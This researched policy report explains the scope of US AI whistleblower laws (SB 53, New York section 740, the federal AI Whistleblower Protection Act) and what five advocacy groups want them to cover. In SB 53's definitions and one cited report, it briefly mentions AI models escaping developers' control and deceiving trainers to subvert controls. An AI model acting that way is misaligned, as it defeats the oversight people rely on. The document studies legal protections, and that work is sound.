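# Whistleblower organizations on what AI whistleblower laws should cover

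## What AI whistleblower laws allow people to report

A whistleblower law forbids employers to fire or otherwise punish workers for reporting certain matters to certain people. Which matters are covered varies considerably between laws, and this is important for people who work on artificial intelligence because much of what worries them breaks no law. In the United States, whether AI workers are protected when they report any serious harm or broken law, or only a looming catastrophe, currently depends on the state where they work and, in California, on their job.

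Five nonprofit organizations work with people who may need these laws. The National Whistleblower Center campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws across many industries. The Government Accountability Project has represented whistleblowers from government and business since the 1970s. Psst.org runs an encrypted online safe where tech workers can leave information about their employers. Whistleblower Aid is a legal group best known for representing Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the only one of the five devoted to AI, advises employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

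The demand to protect more than reports of lawbreaking goes back to an open letter of June 2024. A few weeks earlier, it was reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. (Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative.) Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed the letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It called ordinary protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", when many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).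 OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements, but this did not address the signatories' complaint that an employee who reported dangerous but legal conduct might have no legal claim.

### Three standards for a protected report

The material scope of a whistleblower law is what a person can report and still be protected from retaliation. Its personal scope is who is protected, which could be only employees or also contractors and outside evaluators. People often confuse the two when they discuss SB 53, the AI law California adopted in 2025, because its material scope differs from one group of employees to another.

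American statutes use three standards for what workers may report. A *violation of law* standard protects only reports that the employer has broken a statute or regulation. A *substantial and specific danger* standard protects warnings about dangers to the public even if no law forbids the conduct, and it sets no minimum number of victims. A *catastrophic risk* standard also requires no violation of law, but the danger must be of a listed kind and must pass a threshold of casualties or property damage. The federal bill and the California and New York laws described below add a test of reasonable belief. They protect a worker if a reasonable person in the same position would have believed the report, even if it proves wrong.

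The danger standard comes from the law that protects federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. But Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms.

| Law or proposal | What a person may report | Who has protection | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
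| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Violations of law | Employees in any industry | In force |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Employees and individual contractors in any industry | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Dangers resulting from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
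| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Employees and contractors | Federal bill |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Discussion draft |

### The general laws of California and New York

In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI treats section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of companies that develop frontier models, because most of those companies have their headquarters in the state. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule.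 They may report it to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A notice to California workers, posted by California State University, Dominguez Hills as *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also lists unsafe working conditions, but only with reference to employees' safety or health, and does not mention dangers to the public.

LawAI gives an example of what this leaves out. Suppose internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon once a user has bypassed its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests takes the results to the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release broke a law or regulation.

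The same employee would be in a much better position in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as currently worded in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), covers any activity, policy or practice that the employee reasonably believes violates the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Either is now enough, which is a fairly recent change. An earlier version, which the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King reproduces in *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a violation of law that also created such a danger. The current law also protects former employees and individual independent contractors, and it applies whether or not the matter falls within the person's job duties.

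New York does require the worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The worker may skip this step in several situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. An employee whose managers had read the weapons results and decided to release the model could probably rely on that last exception.

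Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mainly protect reports of illegality. But Illinois also protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger", as LawAI points out, and applies the rule to employees in every industry.

### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). It places transparency duties on "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

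That chapter allows a "covered employee" to report a violation of the new transparency duties. The employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. The wording is the familiar danger standard with its adjectives reversed, so SB 53 can be read as adopting that standard but limiting it to catastrophic risks.

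A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

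- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out risks from information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. The most politically consequential exclusion covers the "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee who fears what a lawful military or intelligence program might do with a model cannot use the catastrophic-risk clause. Separately, the act does not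 apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The personal scope is narrow as well. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Contractors do not qualify, although LawAI noted that an earlier version of the bill would have included them. The Labor Code chapter lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

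- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), or tampering with or theft of them, that leads to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

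### All employees, or only safety staff?

Commentators have disagreed on whether SB 53 protects everyone at a frontier developer or only its safety staff, but the statute's text settles most of the question. The catastrophic-risk clause in section 1107.1(a) applies only to covered employees. Section 1107.1(j), however, preserves section 1102.5 in full and expressly mentions the rights of employees "who are not covered employees" to report violations of the new law. So any employee may report that a developer has broken SB 53 or any other law, but only covered employees may warn of a catastrophic danger that involves no violation. "Catastrophic only" therefore accurately describes what SB 53 added for lawful but dangerous conduct, but not everything an AI employee in California may report.

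SB 53 also expanded what employees can report under section 1102.5 by making some worrying conduct illegal. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. As LawAI observes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, ordinary employees can report violations of any of these duties.

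In the biological-weapon example, an employee whose job is to test models for such dangers is almost certainly covered and may warn the Attorney General or a federal authority directly. An engineer on an unrelated team who saw the same results would need to point to a violation, such as the company misdescribing the tests in public or releasing the model against the terms of its own framework. Without a violation, the engineer has no more protection than section 1102.5 gave employees before 2026.

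It is unclear how many people "responsible for" covers. On a narrow reading, it means only the members of a safety team, or even only those who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI gives an example of how broadly it could be read. Theft of model weights that causes property loss is a critical safety incident, so anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk. The drafting supports this argument a little, because SB 53's transparency chapter counts unauthorized access to weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, while the whistleblower chapter adds property loss. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally. Even so, employees deciding whether to speak up have to guess whether they are covered, and LawAI thinks a court may have to settle the question.

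### Warnings before any harm

A second disagreement is about whether employees can report a danger before it causes harm. Under SB 53, a covered employee with reasonable cause can do so, because the law protects reports about dangers that the developer's activities pose, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not yet happened. LawAI lists among the law's limitations that it does not protect people who warn of the *risk* of critical safety incidents, even through internal channels. Taken alone, that could suggest that an employee must wait for someone to get hurt, but elsewhere in the same analysis LawAI reads the reasonable-cause test as allowing reports before any harm occurs.

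The criticism does hold for two groups. Employees outside the covered group are protected only for reporting violations, and the duty to report incidents mostly begins only after death, injury or other harm, with an exception for deception by a model. The new chapter also does not protect covered employees who warn of a serious incident that would fall short of the catastrophic threshold, such as a loss of control that might kill a few people.

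SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel where covered employees can raise concerns anonymously, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. LawAI warns that an employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose anonymity, and have no claim for retaliation under SB 53.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

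The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), takes the wider approach. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill defines an "AI violation" as either "any violation of Federal law" related to or committed during the development, deployment or use of AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". The danger must be one that AI may pose to national security or to the public's health or safety.

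The bill names national security alongside public health and safety, which New York's law does not, and it has no exclusion for lawful federal activity. But the second part of the definition covers the company's failure to respond to a danger, so the danger alone is not quite enough. An employer could argue that it had responded appropriately, and the outcome would then depend on whether the worker reasonably believed otherwise. The first part covers only violations of federal law. A developer's breach of SB 53, a state law, would count only if it also broke a federal rule or amounted to a failure to respond to a qualifying danger.

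The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any "failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. A report can qualify even if no theft has occurred, and the worker does not have to show that anyone would be harmed.

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, and it sets no minimum for computing power or company revenue. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act, but not disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit as a way to protect trade secrets.

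In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter showed no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out the AI Whistleblower Initiative's proposed changes to the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

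An amendment like this can easily be dropped. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 shows senators still filing amendments to the defense bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", which puts the text on file without adopting it. MeriTalk explained in its coverage of the House bill that the House and Senate must each pass a version and then negotiate a compromise. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the whistleblower provisions before acting on them. As of early December 2026, it was unclear from public accounts what had happened to the amendment.

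### The Great American AI Act draft

A third federal text also uses the violation standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of a broad AI law. Section 113 would protect employees and independent contractors of AI companies who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary mentions no protection for warnings about dangerous but legal conduct, so the employee in the biological-weapon example would again have to identify a violation. Other sections would create federal duties much like SB 53's, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and breaching those duties would presumably count as a violation.

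The draft could also remove existing protections. Section 121 would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and would expire after three years. It exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower chapter seems far more likely to be overridden because it applies only to frontier developers. Safety staff in California would then lose their protection for warning of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and section 113, as the summary describes it, would not restore that protection.

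The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft by mid-June, when the Washington Examiner described the opposition to it in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the draft, was pressing for a September committee session on a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether that bill includes any of the draft's whistleblower provisions.

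## What the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, Psst.org and Whistleblower Aid have said

Three of these four organizations support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who warn of lawful but dangerous conduct and sets no minimum number of victims. The National Whistleblower Center has campaigned for the bill since its introduction, and Psst.org helped write a separate, detailed proposal. The Government Accountability Project has mostly expressed its views by signing joint documents. Whistleblower Aid does not appear to have taken a public position.

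### The National Whistleblower Center

The National Whistleblower Center has the closest ties to the federal bill. It helped Senator Grassley draft the text, according to Justin Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2026 article for the center's supporters. Smulison does not say which parts the center wrote, but the center has never publicly distanced itself from the bill's definition of an "AI violation" and presumably approves of it.

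The center has since changed which harms it emphasizes. In the National Whistleblower Center's May 15, 2025 statement, *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, chairman Stephen Kohn objected to companies rushing out unsafe technology "at the expense of national security". The center also mentioned opaque business practices, abuse and fraud. In another passage from that May, repeated in the center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it described the bill as primarily a safeguard for national security, citing theft by foreign adversaries and the use of AI by terrorists. It looked forward to AI "without the risk of catastrophic impact".

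The National Whistleblower Center's current campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, has a very similar sentence, except that the risks are now "to the public interest". The center warns of both "short term harms and existential risk". Its two examples of harm that has already happened are chatbots whose tendency to agree with users has contributed to mental illness and suicide, and a recent cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face by a model without adequate safeguards. A single suicide is far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the center evidently wants workers to be able to report smaller harms too.

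The center makes its main argument about material scope in Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, also from 2026. He calls the bill's clause on substantial and specific dangers "particularly significant", for much the same reason the signatories of the 2024 open letter gave. He adds that a flaw in a system with millions of users could do harm far beyond the workplace where someone first noticed it. But the specific dangers the article cites are extreme ones that Daniel Kokotajlo described at a center event in 2025: losing control of superintelligent AI, and the power it would give to whoever controlled it.

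The center sometimes describes a broader law than the one it helped draft. In his article on the survey, Smulison says AI workers should be free to report harm to civil rights, among other things, and to tell the public as well as regulators. The bill does not protect disclosures to the public, and its danger clause does not mention civil rights, so an employee who discovered that a hiring model was biased would probably have to argue that it violated federal discrimination law. The center may want more than the bill offers, but it seems more likely that it was summarizing loosely for supporters.

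The same article cites a Marist poll in which 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protection for people who report corporate fraud. This is good evidence that whistleblowers are popular, but weak evidence about what the laws should cover, because the question was about fraud, which is already illegal, and not about lawful dangers.

The federal bill offers whistleblowers no rewards. The National Whistleblower Center explains that Congress typically adds them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Some AI employees can instead use the Dodd-Frank Act, which pays for information leading to successful enforcement of securities law. A worker who warns about a lawful danger could therefore gain protection from the federal bill but would have no obvious way to get a reward.

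### Psst.org

Psst.org's fullest statement is a joint one. Two of its staff, Jennifer Gibson and Kristin Brown, wrote a June 2025 report with Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and researchers from two AI policy groups. In it, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, begin with catastrophic risks such as AI-designed viruses, cyberattacks on hospitals and reservoirs, and models that deceive their trainers. One might expect them to propose a law limited to catastrophes. Their ideal law would instead protect employees who tell their employer or the government about anything they reasonably believe to be one of the following:

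- a violation of state or federal law;
- a significant risk to public welfare, which includes harm to individuals and the environment as well as to public safety;
- a breach of the company's public commitments, such as a promise about AI safety on its website.

They want courts to interpret "reasonable belief" broadly to "catch and prevent all of the potential catastrophes", even if some employees are honestly mistaken. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, and broad protection is the way to hear about them in time. An employee who sees a model perform unexpectedly well at designing viruses may not know whether the result could lead to fifty deaths, or to any. If the employee is protected only when that judgment is correct, the safe choice is to say nothing.

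Wilson and colleagues make this argument about mistaken reports and do not discuss a casualty threshold directly. But it applies easily to such a threshold, especially as they say that a "lack of clarity around what is an actual safety concern" makes speaking up riskier. They quote one AI employee who knew of no government channels for whistleblowers and believed that using them would breach a confidentiality agreement. Someone in that position is unlikely to work out whether a concern meets a complicated legal definition. The quotation comes from an anonymous survey whose full results were still unpublished, so it does not show how common such confusion is.

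A broad law could also lead to many reports of minor risks, because a "significant risk" to a single individual could cover much of what happens at a company with hundreds of millions of users. Wilson and colleagues answer the objection that whistleblowers might reveal trade secrets, but they do not consider whether regulators could cope with these reports.

Their protection for reports of broken promises is meant to compensate for the lack of AI regulation. They describe a complaint that OpenAI employees made in July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. They say the employees argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. A company could avoid this argument by promising nothing, which would leave its employees unprotected however dangerous its models were. The public-welfare clause covers employees in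 that position. SB 53, which became law three months after the report, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, making some commitments legal duties.

Wilson and colleagues also want to broaden the Defend Trade Secrets Act. This federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to the government if the information concerns a legal violation, and the change would extend it to significant risks to public welfare. Otherwise, a worker could be protected from dismissal for reporting a danger that breaks no law and still be sued over the confidential documents used to prove it.

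Psst.org's ideal law is broader than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which it nevertheless urges Congress to pass. The bill leaves out violations of state law and broken public commitments, and its danger clause does not mention the environment. Psst.org therefore seems to support the bill as a good compromise.

### The June 2025 letter for the federal bill

On June 10, 2025, all three supporters of the bill signed a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee was responsible for the bill. The National Whistleblower Center's *Tech Safety Groups Urge Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Bill* (2025) presents the letter as a matter of national security and accountability. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley lists 22 signatories, including consumer, labor, youth and AI safety groups.

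The signatories argued that insiders have warned about technology before regulators did, and that their disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". They mentioned engineers who exposed the release of powerful models without safeguards, and former staff who revealed data on harm to young people. The signatories clearly support protecting more than reports of lawbreaking, but their short letter does not discuss how serious a danger should have to be, so it does not show whether the 22 groups would agree on a threshold.

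### The December 2025 letter against preemption

Six months later, some in Congress wanted the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, which put state whistleblower protections at risk. The National Whistleblower Center led a letter against the idea, according to *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Ten organizations and seven individuals signed the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), dated December 2. They included the Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, Transparency International U.S., Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Whistleblower Aid and the AI Whistleblower Initiative did not sign.

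Most of the letter's examples are everyday harms. The signatories cite leaked internal guidelines at Meta that allowed chatbots to have romantic and sensual conversations with minors. They also cite Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and say that no OpenAI employee would have been legally protected for reporting such concerns outside the company. Their other examples include AI decisions about jobs and housing, and biometric surveillance without a warrant.

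Their case against preemption has three parts:

1. Preemption would remove the safety standards that states have adopted while Congress has not acted. Whistleblowers need these standards because they "define what risks employees can report".
2. It would undermine protection for people who report violations. Many states protect employees who report that a company has broken the law, and by the signatories' count 47 also forbid firing someone for reporting a violation of state public policy. Without the AI laws, employees would have only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".
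3. It would end protection for people who warn of catastrophic risks when no one has broken a law, which SB 53 provides.

The second part describes a real weakness of the violation of law standard, which covers less whenever legislators repeal or override a rule. Wilson and colleagues, who count 44 states with a public policy exception instead of 47, provide some support by reporting that courts have required employees to identify a specific statutory violation. An employee who relied on a state AI law would lose the claim if that law were repealed or overridden. Still, the signatories go a little far in calling the remaining protections "hollow", because laws against fraud and discrimination would normally survive a measure aimed at AI laws, and employees could still report violations of those.

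The signatories also say that preemption would keep the AI Whistleblower Protection Act from reaching its full potential. This argument is more convincing about enforcement than about scope. The bill's clause on violations does not cover breaches of state law anyway. But people risk their livelihoods partly in the hope that someone will act on what they report, and an agency with no rule to enforce may be unable to do much.

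In the third part, the signatories praise SB 53 for breaking "new ground". They call its protection essential because the most dangerous practices may not yet be illegal, or may be hard to foresee and regulate. They do not mention that the catastrophic-risk clause covers only employees with certain safety responsibilities. Later that month, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. The signatories also list "power grabs" among the risks that make such laws important, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include the term.

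The three groups support a broader standard than SB 53's catastrophic one, but their letter shows that they want to keep the law. SB 53 added to what Californians could already report, and it may be the only protection available to safety staff worried about lawful conduct. The letter is not evidence that the groups think other legislatures should copy the law's threshold.

The signatories reject any deal in which Congress would pass whistleblower protections in return for overriding state AI laws. They want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to be a federal minimum that states can build on. The Great American AI Act draft included much the same deal the following June. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) lists both whistleblower protections and preemption of certain state laws among the draft's contents.

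The draft would partly address the signatories' objections, because employees could report breaches of its new federal duties, including mandatory outside audits, which would replace some state duties. It would do less to address the third part of their argument, because it appears not to cover warnings about dangers that break no law. The three groups would probably oppose it for that reason, but this is an inference from what they signed before the draft existed.

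### The Government Accountability Project

The Government Accountability Project endorsed the federal bill early. On June 2, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) named it as one of six endorsers, along with the National Whistleblower Center. Its endorsement and the two letters place it among the supporters of the substantial and specific danger standard. It is unclear whether its staff have argued for that standard in testimony or articles, or what they think of SB 53 beyond the praise in the December letter.

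Its staff have explained their support for a related bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act, which would protect people who report violations of consumer protection and antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission. When sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2024, Maya Efrati, the organization's deputy director of legislation, called it a chance to apply "cohesive rights across federal agencies" (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan Reintroduce Legislation to Safeguard Whistleblowers and Consumers*, 2024). The same release lists the National Whistleblower Center among nine endorsers. The center had already welcomed the first version of the bill (Orr, *Reps. Schakowsky, Trahan Introduce FTC Whistleblower Act*, 2021).

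A new version of the bill followed on October 9, 2026, this time with a Republican sponsor. The Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) reuses Efrati's words from 2024, so the Government Accountability Project very probably supports this version too. The National Whistleblower Center is also likely to support it, since it supported the earlier versions.

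The bill would apply across the industries that the commission regulates and does not single out AI. An employee could use it to report that a chatbot company had deceived parents about its product's safety, if that broke consumer protection law. It would not help an employee who thought the product was dangerous but could not identify a violation. An organization that supports the bill therefore wants better protection for people who report everyday lawbreaking, and may also want a broader standard for AI.

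### Whistleblower Aid

Whistleblower Aid's name is missing from all four of the public lists that show where the other organizations stand.

| Document | National Whistleblower Center | Government Accountability Project | Psst.org | Whistleblower Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers of the federal bill, June 2, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Letter for the federal bill, June 10, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
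| Letter against preemption, December 2, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endorsers of the FTC Whistleblower Act, 2024 version | Yes | Yes | No | No |

These absences are very weak evidence of its views. Psst.org was also missing from the first list of endorsers, but it signed a letter supporting the same bill eight days later. An organization may stay off a letter because nobody asked it to sign, because it focuses on clients rather than legislation, or because it disagrees with a single paragraph.

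Whistleblower Aid's cases don't show what it thinks a new AI law should cover either, because a legal group can represent someone under existing law without taking a position on new laws. Its best-known client, Frances Haugen, disclosed harm to young people that was nothing like a catastrophe in SB 53's sense, and the sponsors of the FTC Whistleblower Act cite her as a reason to pass their bill.

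## What the AI Whistleblower Initiative asks of lawmakers and of companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has explained its views on material scope in more detail than the other four organizations. It wants the law to protect workers who report either violations of law or any substantial danger to the public. It has also backed a law limited to catastrophes when that was what legislators were offering. It asks much less of AI companies. It wants them to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, whatever those policies cover.

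Karl Koch, a former management consultant who had also founded a software business, started the group in 2024. It was first called OAISIS but had changed its name by July 2025, when AIWI (2025) announced a campaign aimed at AI companies. The group helps insiders at these companies find lawyers and financial support. Its Third Opinion service lets them question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The service is most useful to people who are unsure how serious a problem is, and AIWI often raises that uncertainty in its comments on legislation.

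### Comments on the first draft of SB 53

AIWI commented on SB 53 in 2025, soon after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in California. His draft protected employees who reported a "critical risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of 100 or more deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm had to fall into one of four categories. The draft also protected employees who reported that a company was making misleading statements about how it managed such risks.

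In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, AIWI supported the draft even without changes. It thought the draft was meant to cover extreme risks while provoking as little opposition as possible, and it kept its suggestions within that aim. It therefore asked California only to define catastrophe more broadly, not to protect warnings about every substantial danger.

AIWI graded its requests as "critical" or "important". It graded lowering the thresholds for casualties and damage as important. The critical request was to stop listing the ways a catastrophe could happen, or at least to add a catch-all category for any other harm that was large enough. AIWI gave the example of an employee who learns that a customer is using a model to run electricity grids and that the model could mismanage them. The damage could exceed $1 billion, but the case did not seem to fit any of the four listed categories.

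The legislature later cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, but it left the damage threshold alone and did not add a catch-all. SB 53 would probably still not cover the grid example, because a model that runs a grid badly under its operator's control is not helping to make a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control. AIWI also wanted the law to cover specialized systems, such as biology models, regardless of training cost, but SB 53 still applies only to developers of very large general-purpose models.

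AIWI also asked what would happen to employees who misjudged the size of a risk, for example if the likely damage was only $500 million. An employee who reasonably expected $1 billion in damage should keep protection even if the true figure is half that, but one who never expected more than $500 million would have no protection under the draft. AIWI wanted the law to protect anyone who reported in good faith, partly because a danger that ends in catastrophe may at first just "look odd", and partly because it feared that high thresholds would discourage valid reports.

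After SB 53 became law, Ganz and Koch welcomed its new rights in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. (Abra Ganz leads research on AI whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank.) But they objected that the law relies on employees to risk their careers by reporting specific dangers, because companies don't have to report them until after harm has occurred. They urged California's Office of Emergency Services to set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments. Each new requirement would probably also give employees outside the safety team another violation to report.

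### The 2026 best-practice guide

By July 2026 AIWI was asking for more. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that a statute, whether a new AI law or an amendment to a general one, protect reports of "dangers to public health and safety", as New York does, and reports of violations of state or federal law. They omit New York's words "substantial and specific" here but praise that standard elsewhere in the guide, so they are presumably not asking for protection for reports of trivial dangers.

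Ganz and Koch call a threshold like SB 53's "a lower bar", meaning that lawmakers who adopted it would be settling for less, although a worker has to show a much greater danger under SB 53 than in New York. Even with that threshold, Ganz and Koch would drop SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe could happen and protect warnings about any harm on that scale, much as AIWI asked in 2025.

In AIWI's recommendation, Ganz and Koch first say that AI whistleblower laws should specifically protect disclosures about catastrophic risks, and they present the broader standard as the ideal way to do this. Koch and his co-authors from Psst.org had made a similar argument in their June 2025 report.

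Ganz and Koch want new AI laws to protect reports of violations, even though older laws often do so already, because a new law may protect more people. Suppose a state's general law covers only employees, while its AI law also covers outside evaluators who test models. An evaluator who reported a violation would be protected only if the AI law covered such reports.

They also want laws to protect "duty speech", meaning disclosures that people make as part of their normal work. If a tester were fired after telling a manager about alarming results, the employer might argue that the tester was only doing their job and was not a whistleblower. This argument could defeat much of the law's purpose for safety staff, since their job is to look for dangers.

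### Removing "failure to appropriately respond" from the federal bill

That same month, Koch and Ganz proposed changes to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other researchers, Mark Gitau and Raqda Sayidali. The four want Congress to pass the bill and think it already meets most of the requirements for a strong law. One clause protects a worker who reports a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". Their most important amendment on scope would delete the words about the company's response, so that reporting the danger would be enough.

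They see three problems with the current wording:

1. A worker would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. They say that no comparable statute requires both.
2. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and the term has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. It could take years of court cases to establish one, and until then workers and their lawyers would have to guess.
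3. An employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the worker therefore had no protection.

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose model gives extremely effective help with biological weapons, adds a filter for dangerous questions shortly before releasing the model. An employee who thinks the filter is useless goes to a federal agency, and the company fires her. With the amendment, she would only need to have reasonably believed that the release posed a substantial and specific danger. Under the current bill, the company could also argue that the filter was an appropriate response, perhaps using test results she had never seen.

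Gitau and colleagues slightly overstate the burden. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so the employee would not have to prove that the filter was inadequate. But they do not mention that the clause, read literally, does not protect a warning given before the company has had any chance to respond, because the company has not yet failed to do anything. The first person to notice a danger will often tell a manager at that stage. Leaving that warning unprotected would be strange, since the bill expressly protects internal reports.

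The phrase may be meant to keep employees from reporting dangers that a company is already handling well, since frontier companies regularly find dangerous capabilities in their models and build safeguards against them. But employees who are satisfied with the safeguards have little reason to risk their careers by going to the government. The law for federal employees has also worked without such a condition, so Gitau and colleagues are probably right that Congress would lose little by removing the phrase.

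### Adding violations of state AI laws

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect reports of violations of state AI laws. They argue that states are regulating AI faster than Congress, and cite laws passed or under consideration in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. They would add state regulators and attorneys general to the officials who can receive a protected report. They accept that covering state law in a federal statute creates legal complications, but note that their change is limited to laws about AI.

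Section 1102.5 already protects employees in California when they report violations of state law, so the amendment would help them less than it would help contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employees would still gain access to the federal bill's remedies, which include double back pay.

The amendment would be much less useful if Congress overrode state AI laws. AIWI did not sign the December 2025 letter against preemption, but this probably does not mean it disagreed. Gitau and colleagues list the letter as further reading, and Ganz and Koch warned in their article on SB 53 that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would remove insiders' ability to speak up.

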